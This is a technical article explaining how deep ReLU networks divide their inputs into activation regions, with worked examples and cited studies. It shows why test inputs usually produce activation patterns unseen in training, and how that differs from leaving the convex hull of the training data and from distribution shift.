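# How Deep ReLU Networks Generalise to Inputs with Activation Patterns Unseen in Training

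## How a ReLU network divides its inputs into linear pieces

An artificial neural network is a function from an input, such as the pixels of an image, to an output, such as a probability for each of the ten digits that the image might show. It consists of simple units that stand in layers. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more constant (its bias), and puts the total through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. In a ReLU network that function is the rectified linear unit,

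ReLU(u) = max(0, u),

which leaves a positive total as it is and turns a negative one into zero. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, describe it as the most commonly used activation function and trace its first use in neural networks to 2010. The layers between the input and the output are the hidden layers, and a deep network has several of them.

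The weights and biases come from training. A training set is a collection of inputs with known correct outputs, and a loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. An algorithm, usually some form of stochastic gradient descent, adjusts the weights and biases step by step to lower the loss on the training set. The developers then run the network on a test set, a collection of examples not used in training. The network generalises if it also does well on the test set, and has overfitted if it does well only on the training set.

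ReLU networks are easier to analyse than most because ReLU consists of two straight pieces. For any given input, each unit is either active, with a positive output, or inactive, with an output of zero. When the set of active units is fixed, the whole network is a single linear function. Different sets of active units generally give different linear functions.

Ji, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks*, observe that in deep networks the test inputs "overwhelmingly induce unseen activation patterns", meaning combinations of active and inactive units that no training example produced. The network therefore typically answers a test input with a linear function that it never applied to a training example. It is rather odd, then, that large networks still answer many test inputs correctly, which raises the questions of why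 they do and how to tell beforehand where they will fail.

### Patterns, regions and local linear functions

The ReLU units of a network can be numbered from 1 to M in any fixed order. The activation pattern of an input is the list of M zeros and ones with a 1 in position j if unit j is active and a 0 if it is not. A unit whose total is exactly zero counts as inactive. An activation region is the set of all inputs that share one pattern. Every input has exactly one pattern, so the regions never overlap, and together they fill the input space.

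A pattern can also record only some of the units. In their experiments on large networks, Ji and colleagues recorded only the last ReLU layer to keep the computation manageable. The resulting regions are coarser, and the network is piecewise linear rather than linear within each one. The algebra below requires a pattern that records every hidden unit.

Write W₁, W₂ and so on for the matrices of weights, layer by layer, and b₁, b₂ and so on for the vectors of biases. For a given pattern, let D₁ be the square matrix that has the first hidden layer's zeros and ones along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let D₂ be the same for the second hidden layer. Multiplying by D₁ lets the totals of the active units through and sets the others to zero, which is exactly what ReLU does to every input in that region. A network with two hidden layers and a plain linear output layer is therefore

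f(x) = W₃ D₂ (W₂ D₁ (W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

Within one activation region D₁ and D₂ are constant, so the brackets multiply out to f(x) = Ax + c, with

A = W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁ and c = W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ b₁ + W₃ D₂ b₂ + b₃.

This is the region's local linear function, though strictly it is affine because of the constant c. Ji and colleagues call it a "subfunction", while Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *AffineLens*, refer to its "effective weights" and "effective biases". Adding layers only adds more factors. The weight matrices are the same in every region, and only the zeros and ones in the D matrices change.

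Each region is a convex polyhedron, meaning that it has flat sides and contains the straight line between any two of its points. A first-layer unit's total is a linear function of the input, so the unit is active on one side of a hyperplane (a line, if the input has two dimensions) and inactive on the other. Fixing the unit's state therefore restricts the input to one side. Once the states of the first layer are fixed, each second-layer unit's total is also a linear function of the input, so fixing its state adds another condition of the same kind, and so on through the layers. The region is the set of inputs that satisfy all of these conditions.

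### A network with two inputs and three units

Take the network

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

Unit 1 is active when x₁ is positive, unit 2 when x₂ is positive, and unit 3 when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1. Three units with two states each could form eight patterns, but only seven occur. The pattern (0,0,1) is impossible because x₁ and x₂ cannot both be zero or less and add up to more than 1.

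Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, recall the classical result that m hyperplanes in general position divide an n-dimensional space into C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,n) pieces, where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of m. For three lines in a plane, this gives 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 pieces. General position here means that no two of the lines are parallel and the three do not meet at one point. Large networks have far too many pieces for a list like the one below.

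Now let the training set contain the four inputs (0.3, 0.3), (−1, 0.5), (0.5, −1) and (1, 1).

| Pattern | Inputs in the region | Local linear function | Training example |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 | none |
| (1,0,0) | x₁ > 0, x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ | (0.5, −1) |
| (0,1,0) | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | x₂ | (−1, 0.5) |
| (1,1,0) | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ + x₂ | (0.3, 0.3) |
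| (1,0,1) | x₁ > 0, x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | −x₁ − 2x₂ + 2 | none |
| (0,1,1) | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | −2x₁ − x₂ + 2 | none |
| (1,1,1) | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | −x₁ − x₂ + 2 | (1, 1) |

Each training example sits alone in its region, and three regions are empty.

Suppose a test input is (2, −0.5). Its first coordinate is positive, its second is negative, and they add up to 1.5, so its pattern is (1,0,1). No training example produced that pattern, but each unit was in the same state for at least one training example. Unit 1 was active for three of them, unit 2 was inactive for (0.5, −1), and unit 3 was active for (1, 1).

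The three units have input weights (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) and biases 0, 0 and −1. The output weights are (1, 1, −2), and multiplying them by the diagonal matrix with entries 1, 0, 1 gives (1, 0, −2). The prediction therefore has a slope of 1 − 2 = −1 in x₁, a slope of −2 in x₂, and a constant of (−2)·(−1) = 2. The local linear function is −x₁ − 2x₂ + 2, which equals −2 + 1 + 2 = 1 at (2, −0.5). The activation pattern alone does not determine whether 1 is the right answer, because that depends on the task.

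### How far apart two patterns are

An unseen pattern can still be close to a seen one. The usual measure is the Hamming distance, the number of units in which two patterns differ. The test pattern (1,0,1) is at distance 1 from the pattern of the input (0.5, −1), which differs only in unit 3, and from that of (1, 1), which differs only in unit 2. It is at distance 2 from the pattern of (0.3, 0.3) and at distance 3 from that of (−1, 0.5), which differs in every unit.

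Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks* that, with one hidden layer, a straight path from one input to another flips one entry of the pattern at each boundary. A straight path cannot cross the same line twice, so the Hamming distance is the number of lines between the two inputs. The path from (−1, 0.5) to (2, −0.5) crosses all three lines, and the pattern changes from (0,1,0) to (1,1,0), then to (1,0,0), and finally to (1,0,1).

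Flipping one unit changes one diagonal entry in one of the D matrices. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) proves that the matrix A then changes by a matrix of rank one, so the flip adds or removes a single direction of linear influence. In the example, the step from (1,1,1) to (1,0,1) removes unit 2's contribution, x₂, and turns −x₁ − x₂ + 2 into −x₁ − 2x₂ + 2. The step from (1,0,0) to (1,0,1) adds unit 3's contribution, −2(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and turns x₁ into −x₁ − 2x₂ + 2. Hamming distance counts flips without measuring how much each one changes the function, so both steps have length 1 even though flipping unit 3 changes the slopes much more than flipping unit 2.

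Units in deeper layers can have boundaries that bend. Suppose the example has a second hidden layer with one unit, unit 4, which computes ReLU(f(x₁, x₂) − 0.5). Its boundary is where f = 0.5. This is the line x₁ + x₂ = 0.5 in the region (1,1,0) and x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 in the region (1,1,1), and the boundary changes direction wherever it crosses a first-layer line. Hanin and Rolnick call such boundaries "bent hyperplanes". This one cuts six of the seven regions in two and misses only (0,0,0), where f is zero throughout, so the enlarged network has 13 activation regions. Gaines and Bi (2026) draw a network of the same shape, also with 13 regions, in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*. The bent boundary in their drawing is a closed loop, while the one here consists of two separate curves.

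On the straight line from (0.1, 0.1) to (1, 1), unit 4 switches on when x₁ + x₂ passes 0.5, unit 3 switches on at 1, and unit 4 switches off again at 1.5. The Hamming distance from the starting pattern goes 0, 1, 2, 1, so it falls at the end even though the input keeps moving away from the start. Lewandowski and colleagues call this effect space folding and show that it needs at least two hidden layers. In a deep network, then, closeness of patterns is different from closeness of inputs, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

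According to Gaines and Bi, two regions that share a face differ in the state of exactly one unit, at any depth. Their claim excludes a negligible set of degenerate weights. Lewandowski and colleagues report neighbouring regions that differ in more than one unit, but their example comes from CantorNet, a network with specially constructed weights, so the two claims are compatible.

### Activation regions and linear regions

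Much of the literature speaks of "linear regions", which does not always mean activation regions. Hanin and Rolnick define an activation region by which units are active, and a linear region only by the function the network computes, as a connected piece of the input space within which the network's slope does not jump. Neighbouring activation regions with the same local linear function therefore belong to one linear region. If the output weight of unit 3 in the example is changed from −2 to 0, unit 3 still switches on and off across the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, so there are still seven activation regions, but the output no longer depends on unit 3 and only four linear regions remain. The same happens on a larger scale when a whole layer is inactive. Linear regions also need not be convex. A network never has more linear regions than activation regions, and Hanin and Rolnick prove that the two counts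 are very similar for typical weights.

*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) collects six definitions of a linear region from earlier papers, no two of them equivalent. Two use activation patterns and differ in whether a region without any area counts. The other four depend only on the function and differ in whether a region must be convex or connected, and in how they treat boundaries. A small network that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)) has seven regions under the broadest definition, five if regions without area are excluded, four if the pieces need only be convex, and three under each of the remaining definitions. In the original three-unit example, all seven regions have area and each has a different local linear function, so every definition gives seven.

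This confusion has led to errors in published work. Stargalla and colleagues list claims that are false under the definition given in the same paper but true under another, and an algorithm that counts a different kind of region from the one its author intended. Huchette and colleagues use "linear region" to mean a set of inputs that activate the same units, which is an activation region.

Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting a network's regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions, even with a single hidden layer. This places it among the hardest problems of counting solutions, and almost nobody expects a fast general method. The proof starts from a problem already known to be #P-hard, counting the pieces into which a set of hyperplanes cuts a space, and builds a network with exactly one region per piece.

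Even deciding whether a network with two or more hidden layers has more than one region is NP-hard under the four definitions based on the function. The proof converts a logical formula into a network whose output is zero everywhere unless some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. Under the two definitions based on activation patterns, the same question is trivial because any nonzero weight in the first layer creates a second region.

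Listing every region exactly is still possible on a small scale. The method of Wei and colleagues finds every region within a bounded part of the input space by solving a linear program for each boundary it might cross. Gaines and Bi note that computing the full arrangement is infeasible for most networks. Studying unseen patterns does not require the full arrangement. Running the network once on an input gives that input's pattern, which can then be checked for a match among the stored patterns of the training examples.

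## Unseen patterns, the convex hull and distribution shift are three different things

A test input can be new because it produces an unseen activation pattern, because it lies outside the convex hull of the training inputs (the smallest convex set that contains them all), or because it comes from a different source than the training data, such as another camera. Writers use "extrapolation" for any of these, and they are easy to confuse. The pattern depends on the network's weights, while the hull depends only on the data and the coordinates that describe them. The source sometimes can't be identified from the input itself.

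### Which units the pattern records

For a trained network and a set S of recorded units, p(x) is the activation pattern of an input x on the units in S. The pattern of a test input x is unseen if p(x) differs from p(xᵢ) for every training input xᵢ. Region coverage is the share of test inputs whose pattern matches that of at least one training input.

If S contains no units, every input has the same empty list, so the whole input space is one region and coverage is 100%. Adding a unit to S can split a region but never merge two, because inputs that agree on every unit in the larger set also agree on every unit in the smaller one. An input whose pattern is unseen therefore still has an unseen pattern as S grows, and coverage can only fall or stay the same. When S contains every unit of a large network, coverage can be close to zero.

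The three-unit network shows the whole range. Its four training examples have the patterns (1,1,0), (0,1,0), (1,0,0) and (1,1,1). Take four test inputs and add the units one at a time:

| Recorded units | (2, −0.5) | (0.2, 0.6) | (−1, −1) | (−0.5, 2) | Region coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | seen | seen | seen | seen | 100% |
| 1 | seen | seen | seen | seen | 100% |
| 1 and 2 | seen | seen | unseen | seen | 75% |
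| 1, 2 and 3 | unseen | seen | unseen | unseen | 25% |

The choice of units also matters. Recording units 2 and 3 gives 75% again, but the uncovered input is now (2, −0.5) instead of (−1, −1). This input is new because it activates unit 3 but not unit 2, a combination that shows up only when both units are recorded.

High coverage is therefore easy to achieve when the pattern is coarse, but a match is then less informative. With only units 1 and 3 in S, the input (2, −0.5) matches the training example (1, 1), yet the network applies −x₁ − 2x₂ + 2 to the input and −x₁ − x₂ + 2 to the training example.

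Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, define patterns for any run of consecutive layers. Patterns that start at a later layer divide up the inputs to that layer, not the inputs to the network. They plotted a two-dimensional slice of these regions for a late layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, and noted that starting from an earlier layer would give far more boundaries. Ji and colleagues' choice of the last ReLU layer is one of several possible choices. A coverage figure means little without a list of the recorded units, because two papers that record different layers can report very different figures without contradicting each other.

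### Smooth activations and attention

Many current networks use smooth functions in place of ReLU, and then the regions are no longer exactly linear. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, explain what takes their place. For a unit with total u, ReLU makes a hard choice between two linear functions, 0 and u. They replace the choice with a probability. The unit is active with probability σ(ηu), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) and η sets how sharp the choice is, and its output is the average of the two functions under that probability:

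u · σ(ηu) + 0 · (1 − σ(ηu)) = u · σ(ηu).

With η = 1 this is the sigmoid gated linear unit. If training can adjust η, it is swish, which other researchers had found by trial and error. As η grows without limit, the formula approaches ReLU, and at η = 0 it is the linear function u/2.

When the small network uses this unit with η = 1, the input (2, −0.5) gives totals of 2, −0.5 and 0.5, so the units are active with probabilities of about 0.88, 0.38 and 0.62. The output is 0.95, close to the ReLU version's output of exactly 1, but it is computed quite differently. With one hidden layer, the output is an average of the linear functions of all eight patterns, weighted by each pattern's probability. The input's own pattern, (1,0,1), has a weight of only 0.88 × 0.62 × 0.62, or about 34%. At (12, −5), which has the same pattern but is much farther from every boundary, the weight is about 99%.

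Each total still has a sign, so activation patterns, unseen patterns and the Hamming distance can be defined as before. Two inputs with the same pattern are no longer guaranteed to get the same linear function, though this still holds approximately away from the boundaries. Balestriero and Baraniuk point out that the hard choice contains no information about how close an input is to a boundary, which is also a weakness of patterns in ReLU networks.

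Activation patterns can still be useful in networks with smooth activations. Black and colleagues converted the pre-activations of one such language model, GPT-2 small, into zeros and ones, then grouped pieces of text by the Hamming distance between their patterns. The groups made sense to a reader. For example, one contained "http" and "https", and another contained the decimal points in numbers.

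Attention is a harder case. It is the part of a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that lets each position in a text draw on the others. It uses the softmax function to turn scores for the positions into positive weights that add up to one, then averages the positions' contributions with those weights. Both the weights and the contributions depend on the input, so their product is not linear in the input, even where the state of every unit is fixed.

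*Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) counts affine regions in an idealised "tropical" transformer, where attention adds its own partition based on how it routes information between positions. That partition determines how the number of regions changes with text length. A complete activation pattern for such a network would have to record the routing as well as the states of the units. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (2026) shows that the number of linear regions a transformer can attain grows exponentially with its depth. This result concerns what transformers can represent and does not imply that an ordinary trained transformer is piecewise linear.

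### Extrapolation as leaving the convex hull

The convex hull of the training inputs x₁, …, x_N is the set of points α₁x₁ + … + α_N x_N whose weights αᵢ are non-negative and sum to one. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines interpolation as predicting at a point in this set and extrapolation as predicting anywhere else. In the small example, the hull is the triangle with corners (−1, 0.5), (0.5, −1) and (1, 1), and the fourth training input lies inside it. The test input (2, −0.5) is outside the hull because no training input has a first coordinate above 1.

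An input is outside the hull exactly when there is some direction in which it lies farther out than every training input. This is rare for a single direction chosen in advance. If the new input comes from the same source as the N training inputs, each of the N + 1 inputs is equally likely to be the farthest out, so the chance is 1 in 50,001 for a training set of 50,000. But a space with thousands of dimensions has an enormous variety of directions, and the input only has to be the farthest out in one of them to be outside the hull.

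Balestriero and colleagues give a theorem about N training points and one new point, all drawn uniformly at random from a d-dimensional ball. If N stays below 2^(d/2)/d, the probability that the new point is inside the convex hull of the training points tends to zero as d grows. At d = 100, that threshold is about 11 trillion training points.

They also state the converse, that the probability tends to one above the threshold, but this is doubtful. The 1988 theorem they cite appears to concern a different event, that every point is a corner of the hull. Once N is large enough, some point will probably lie inside the hull, but it does not follow that any particular point will. Their experiments hint at the same problem. At d = 30 the threshold is only about 1,100, yet most test images were still outside the hull with 50,000 training images. This evidence is only suggestive, because image data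 are not uniform in a ball. The number of points needed may well be larger than the formula gives.

The number of examples needed to keep new points inside the convex hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data. Images may lie near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible pixel values, but the manifold's low dimension does not by itself reduce the number of examples needed. Balestriero and colleagues tested this on artificial data. When the points lay on a one-dimensional curve that bent through more and more dimensions, the number of examples needed still grew exponentially. When the points lay in a flat four-dimensional subspace, adding dimensions around it did not change that number.

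They then tested real images from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and the much larger ImageNet. They reduced each image to between 1 and 147 dimensions, either by cropping the centre or by blurring and shrinking it. The share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially as the number of dimensions grew, and was negligible at 147, even though 147 dimensions are only 5% of a CIFAR-10 image. They repeated the test on 10, 20 or 30 randomly chosen coordinates of 512-dimensional representations. One representation was a random linear projection of the pixels, and another was the features of ResNet-18, an image classifier, trained on ImageNet.

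| Test images inside the hull, with 10 / 20 / 30 coordinates | Random projection | Trained ResNet-18 features |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 83% / 12% / 0% | 95% / 52% / 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89% / 41% / 15% | 92% / 21% / 0% |
| ImageNet | 81% / 48% / 22% | 90% / 26% / 1% |

Training does not reliably bring test images into the hull. It helped for digits, though results varied widely between random choices of coordinates, and at 30 coordinates it did worse than a random projection on both sets of photographs. Using all 512 dimensions cannot bring in more images than using a selection of them, because a point inside the hull stays inside when coordinates are dropped. Hull membership thus behaves much like region coverage, falling from all points when no coordinates are measured to almost none when all are.

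Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, found that every full test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 was outside the convex hull of its training set. Every CIFAR-10 test image was also outside the hull when represented by the 64 features that a trained ResNet computes just before its output layer.

He also measured how far outside the hull they were, by finding the weighted average of training images that lies closest to each test image. The figure of about 27% from this work is the distance from the hull to the farthest CIFAR-10 test image, about 3,500, as a share of the hull's diameter, 13,621, which is the distance between the two training images farthest apart. (These rounded numbers give nearer 26%.) The figure doesn't describe a typical test image or the share of test images outside the hull, which is 100%. For comparison, two training images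 are 4,838 apart on average, and the closest pair are 701 apart.

Shuffling the pixels of all the images put the test images orders of magnitude farther from the hull. So real test images are outside the hull but much closer to the training data than arbitrary points would be, which Yousefzadeh calls moderate extrapolation.

### Why hull membership says little about errors

If every test image lies outside the convex hull and a good classifier still gets most of them right, then lying outside the hull cannot explain which images it gets wrong. Balestriero and colleagues also argue that extrapolation in this sense does not indicate how well a model generalises, and they call for geometric definitions that would.

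Yousefzadeh instead concludes that we need to explain how a network extends its decision boundaries beyond the hull. He trained a small ReLU network with 30 units in three ways on points from two classes. Each version separated the training points perfectly, but the boundaries outside the hull differed. In *Over-parameterization*, Yousefzadeh (2022) also argues from polynomials that changing a boundary outside the hull while keeping it the same inside takes more parameters than fitting the training set. These arguments show that the training data do not determine predictions outside the hull, but not that predictions inside it are any more reliable.

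There is some evidence that points outside the convex hull of the training data are harder to classify. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda, 2020) compared classifiers' performance on test points inside and outside the hull for 109 data sets, many with few enough dimensions for test points to fall on both sides. The average F1 score, which combines two kinds of error and equals 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.88 inside and 0.82 outside for random forests, 0.85 and 0.76 for support vector machines, and 0.82 and 0.78 for logistic regression. None of these models is a neural network. Points inside the hull also tend to be closer to training examples, so the gap may be due to distance. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that a point just outside the hull can be easier to classify than a point inside it where the data are sparse.

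Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, did separate the two. For networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, he passed the 128 outputs of the last hidden layer through an autoencoder, a second network that compresses its input to a few numbers and reconstructs it. He then fed the reconstruction back into the frozen classifier. Eight numbers, and in some cases four, were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy. In these compressed coordinates nearly all the test images were inside the convex hull, and he concludes that the networks interpolate after all.

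The compression may create interpolation rather than reveal it. Balestriero and colleagues had warned about this kind of problem. Each corner of a high-dimensional cube lies outside the hull of the other corners, but this was no longer visible when they used eight standard methods to draw such data in two dimensions. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check partly answers the concern, because the compressed coordinates still hold what the classifier needs. Still, the figures above for ten coordinates suggest that the hull of tens of thousands of points in eight dimensions would contain most test images whatever the network does. It is interesting that so few dimensions are enough, but finding the test images inside the hull in those dimensions adds little.

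Bonnasse-Gahot also compared the effects of being inside the hull and being close to a training example. He used 16 compressed dimensions, where about half of the test images were inside the hull and half outside. Whether the network answered correctly depended mostly on closeness, and the effect of being inside the hull was inconsistent across networks and data sets. He therefore drops the hull as a criterion and treats interpolation as staying near the training data.

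### Other definitions of extrapolation

Distance has its own difficulty because it depends on the coordinates. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) illustrates this with a network that learns sin(x) from inputs between −π and π. An input of 3π is far outside that range. If we instead describe each input by the pair (sin x, cos x), all inputs fall on one circle, and 3π lands exactly where π does. The paper says this turns extrapolation into interpolation, but that description relies on distance along the circle. Under the hull definition, any point on the circle that is not in the training set still counts as extrapolation, because it lies outside the hull of the finitely many training points.

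*Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (Ord, 2024) keeps the convex hull but divides the points outside it into two groups, using the affine hull. The affine hull is the set of weighted sums of the training inputs whose weights add up to one but may be negative. It is the smallest flat space that contains the data. In Ord's terms, "extrapolation" means prediction inside the affine hull but outside the convex hull, and "hyperpolation" means prediction outside the affine hull. If a certain pixel is black (zero) in every training image, a test image where that pixel is bright calls for hyperpolation. The distinction matters for a network because the gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies, so no training example affects the weights attached to that pixel. In the three-unit example, the affine hull is the whole plane, so hyperpolation cannot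 arise.

Two papers from 2026 do not use convex hulls. *Into the danger zone* (2026) defines extrapolation as a setting where test inputs may fall entirely outside the support of the training distribution, the region where training inputs can occur. The paper proves error bounds outside the support for very smooth target functions, but the target function in an image-labelling task may not be that smooth.

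*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) predicts that a network will fail when a test input needs directions in tangent feature space that the training data do not cover. Tangent features record how the output would change if each weight changed a little. This definition is the closest to activation patterns, because the states of the units in a ReLU network determine which weights can affect the output. In the paper's experiment with handwritten digits, the classes the network had trained on formed separate groups in this space, while the unseen digits 5 to 9 remained mixed together.

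Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, treats the dispute as a proxy for one about whether networks understand anything, and attributes much of the confusion to a lack of shared terms. That seems right, since Balestriero and colleagues and Bonnasse-Gahot disagree about which space to look at and what to call the result, but hardly about the geometry.

### Distribution shift

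Distribution shift is a change in the source of the data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) divides it into covariate shift, where some kinds of input become more common and others rarer, and concept shift, where the correct output for a given input changes. One of the paper's examples is a classifier that has learned to recognise cows partly by the grass behind them and fails on cows at the beach.

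The same paper uses "extrapolation" in yet another sense, to mean leaving the convex hull of the training *distributions*. Suppose colour predicts the right label 80% of the time in one training source and 90% in another. Mixtures of the two give anything from 80% to 90%. The paper also allows for test sources outside that range, such as one where colour is right 70% of the time. A new source could be well outside this hull even if each of its images looks entirely familiar.

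*Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) describes the hull of the training inputs as a possible test for out-of-distribution inputs, but explains that the test fails in high dimensions because it flags most points. It would flag every CIFAR-10 test image, even though these come from the same source as the training images. Yousefzadeh therefore distinguishes inputs outside the hull from out-of-distribution inputs. An unfamiliar photograph of a cat is outside the hull but within the scope of a CIFAR-10 classifier. A handwritten digit is outside that scope, and the classifier may confidently classify it as a cat.

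### Four hard cases

The small network shows how the three notions differ. Suppose the training source draws both coordinates at random between −3 and 3, and we record all three units.

| Case | Example | Pattern | Convex hull | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test input with an unseen pattern | (2, −0.5) | unseen | outside | same |
| Point inside the hull in an empty region | (−0.2, −0.2) | unseen | inside | same |
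| Remote point in an unbounded region that holds training data | (100, 100) | seen | outside | new |
| Input from a new source with a seen pattern | (0.4, 0.1) | seen | inside | new |

The other four combinations also occur, so knowing any two of the three properties doesn't determine the third. For example, the input (2, 2) has a seen pattern and an ordinary source but lies outside the hull.

The first row is the everyday situation for an image classifier, and it gives no reason to suspect a change of source. Each of the four training examples is alone in its region, so leaving any one of them out of the training set would have made its pattern unseen too. Whether the pattern in the first row counts as seen also depends on which units are recorded. If only units 1 and 3 were recorded, it would count as seen.

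In the second row, the point (−0.2, −0.2) is a weighted average of training inputs, with weights of 0.48 on (−1, 0.5), 0.48 on (0.5, −1) and 0.04 on (1, 1). It is therefore inside the convex hull, but it lies in a gap in the data. *Everything all at once* (2025), a paper on the statistics of environmental exposures, also notes that regions inside the hull may have little or no support in the data. The network's output at a point inside the hull also need not be the weighted average of its outputs at the training inputs. Its outputs at these three inputs are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which average to 0.48 with the same weights, but its output at (−0.2, −0.2) is 0 because all three units are inactive there.

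The input (100, 100) has the same pattern as the training example (1, 1), so the network applies the same function, −x₁ − x₂ + 2, to both. The output is 0 at (1, 1) and −198 at (100, 100). An input with a seen pattern can be arbitrarily far from the training data if the pattern's region is unbounded, and how networks behave at such distances is a separate question from how they behave on unseen patterns.

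For the last row, suppose the new source draws both coordinates between 0 and 0.5. All its inputs share the pattern of (0.3, 0.3) and lie inside the hull, and the old source could have produced any of them. This is still a distribution shift, because it changes how often inputs fall in each region, and therefore the average error. The error may go down. If the network is wrong 1% of the time in this region and 10% of the time overall, moving to the new source cuts its error to 1%, as long as the new inputs are no harder than the old ones from that region. But if the correct answers have also changed, the network will keep giving the old ones, and a monitor that warns only of unseen patterns won't flag any of these inputs.

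## Why most test inputs land in regions with no training example

A training set of 60,000 images can occupy at most 60,000 activation regions, so if a network has vastly more regions than that, nearly all of them contain no training example. Showing that most test inputs land in such regions requires both a count of the regions and evidence of how real inputs spread over them, because a network could have a billion regions while all realistic inputs fall into ten of them.

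### How many regions a network has

A network with M units has at most 2^M patterns, and depth can produce many regions from few units. Huchette and colleagues explain the standard construction for a network with one input between 0 and 1. One layer of n units computes a zigzag with n straight pieces, each covering the full range from 0 to 1. The next layer applies the same zigzag to the result, which breaks every piece into n smaller ones, so L layers give n^L pieces. Three layers of 32 units, 96 units in total, give 32³ = 32,768 pieces.

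This takes carefully chosen weights. A unit can switch many times along a line only if its total repeatedly rises and falls through zero, and Hanin and Rolnick argue that neither random initial weights nor gradient descent is likely to produce this. They trained a network with three layers of 32 units on MNIST and found that, throughout training, lines through the input space crossed roughly one region per unit, or about 96.

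Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, get the same answer by calculation. For a wide network with one input and random Gaussian weights, they derive the expected number of times units switch within an interval. As the interval grows, this number approaches one switch per unit in every layer.

Hanin and Rolnick's main theorem covers any number of inputs d. If the network has at least d units, the average number of activation regions per unit volume of input space is at most

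(T × number of units)^d / d!

The average is over random weights and biases. The constant T depends on how steeply the units' totals change with the input and how tightly the biases cluster, but not directly on depth. If there are fewer units than input dimensions, the bound is 2^M.

The theorem applies only to cubes above a certain size, and it requires the weights and biases to have continuous distributions. It also requires that no two units share a weight. This formally excludes convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, because they reuse the same weights at every position. Hanin and Rolnick expect a similar result for convolutional networks but have not checked the details. The theorem can apply to trained networks, though nothing guarantees that T stays small during training.

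If a line crosses a number of regions proportional to M, then a d-dimensional block should contain a number proportional to M^d, which explains the exponent d. Leaving out T gives a rule of thumb for the total number of regions, M^d/d!. For 96 units and two inputs this is 96²/2 = 4,608, close to the 4,657 pieces into which 96 lines in general position divide a plane. Hanin and Rolnick's networks with three layers of 32 units started with about 4,608 regions and never exceeded this by more than a small factor, even when trained to memorise random labels.

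So the patterns are "surprisingly few" compared with the exponential worst case. They are not few compared with a dataset, because d is in the exponent. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. A single hidden layer of 96 units in general position then produces every one of its 2⁹⁶ patterns somewhere in the input space, which is about 8 × 10²⁸ regions for 60,000 training images. With 10,000 units, the rule of thumb gives roughly 10^1,205. (The theorem alone couldn't establish this, since it is only an upper bound. For one hidden layer, though, the count is exact.)

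Images fill only a tiny part of pixel space, but the regions in that part still seem to outnumber the training examples in all but very small networks. A network restricted to a flat slice with k dimensions is itself a ReLU network with k inputs, so the rule of thumb for the slice is M^k/k!. For 96 units, this gives 4,608 regions in two dimensions, 147,456 in three and about 3.5 million in four. Even this small network therefore has more regions than MNIST has training images once the data vary in three dimensions. With 1,000 units and four dimensions, the figure is above 40 billion. These numbers are only a rough guide, because real images don't lie on flat slices or spread evenly over them.

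### How training examples spread over the regions

He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, measured how many examples share a region. Their redundancy ratio is (n − m)/n for n examples that occupy m regions. It is zero if every example has its own region and close to one if they all fall in a few. The small network's four training examples occupy four regions, so the ratio is zero. A fifth example at (0.2, 0.6) would have the same activation pattern as (0.3, 0.3) and raise the ratio to (5 − 4)/5 = 20%.

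He et al. recorded every ReLU unit. They tested five convolutional networks on MNIST (VGG-18, ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNeXt-26 and DenseNet-28) and four on CIFAR-10 (VGG-19, ResNet-18, ResNet-20 and ResNet-32). The ratio was almost zero for all nine.

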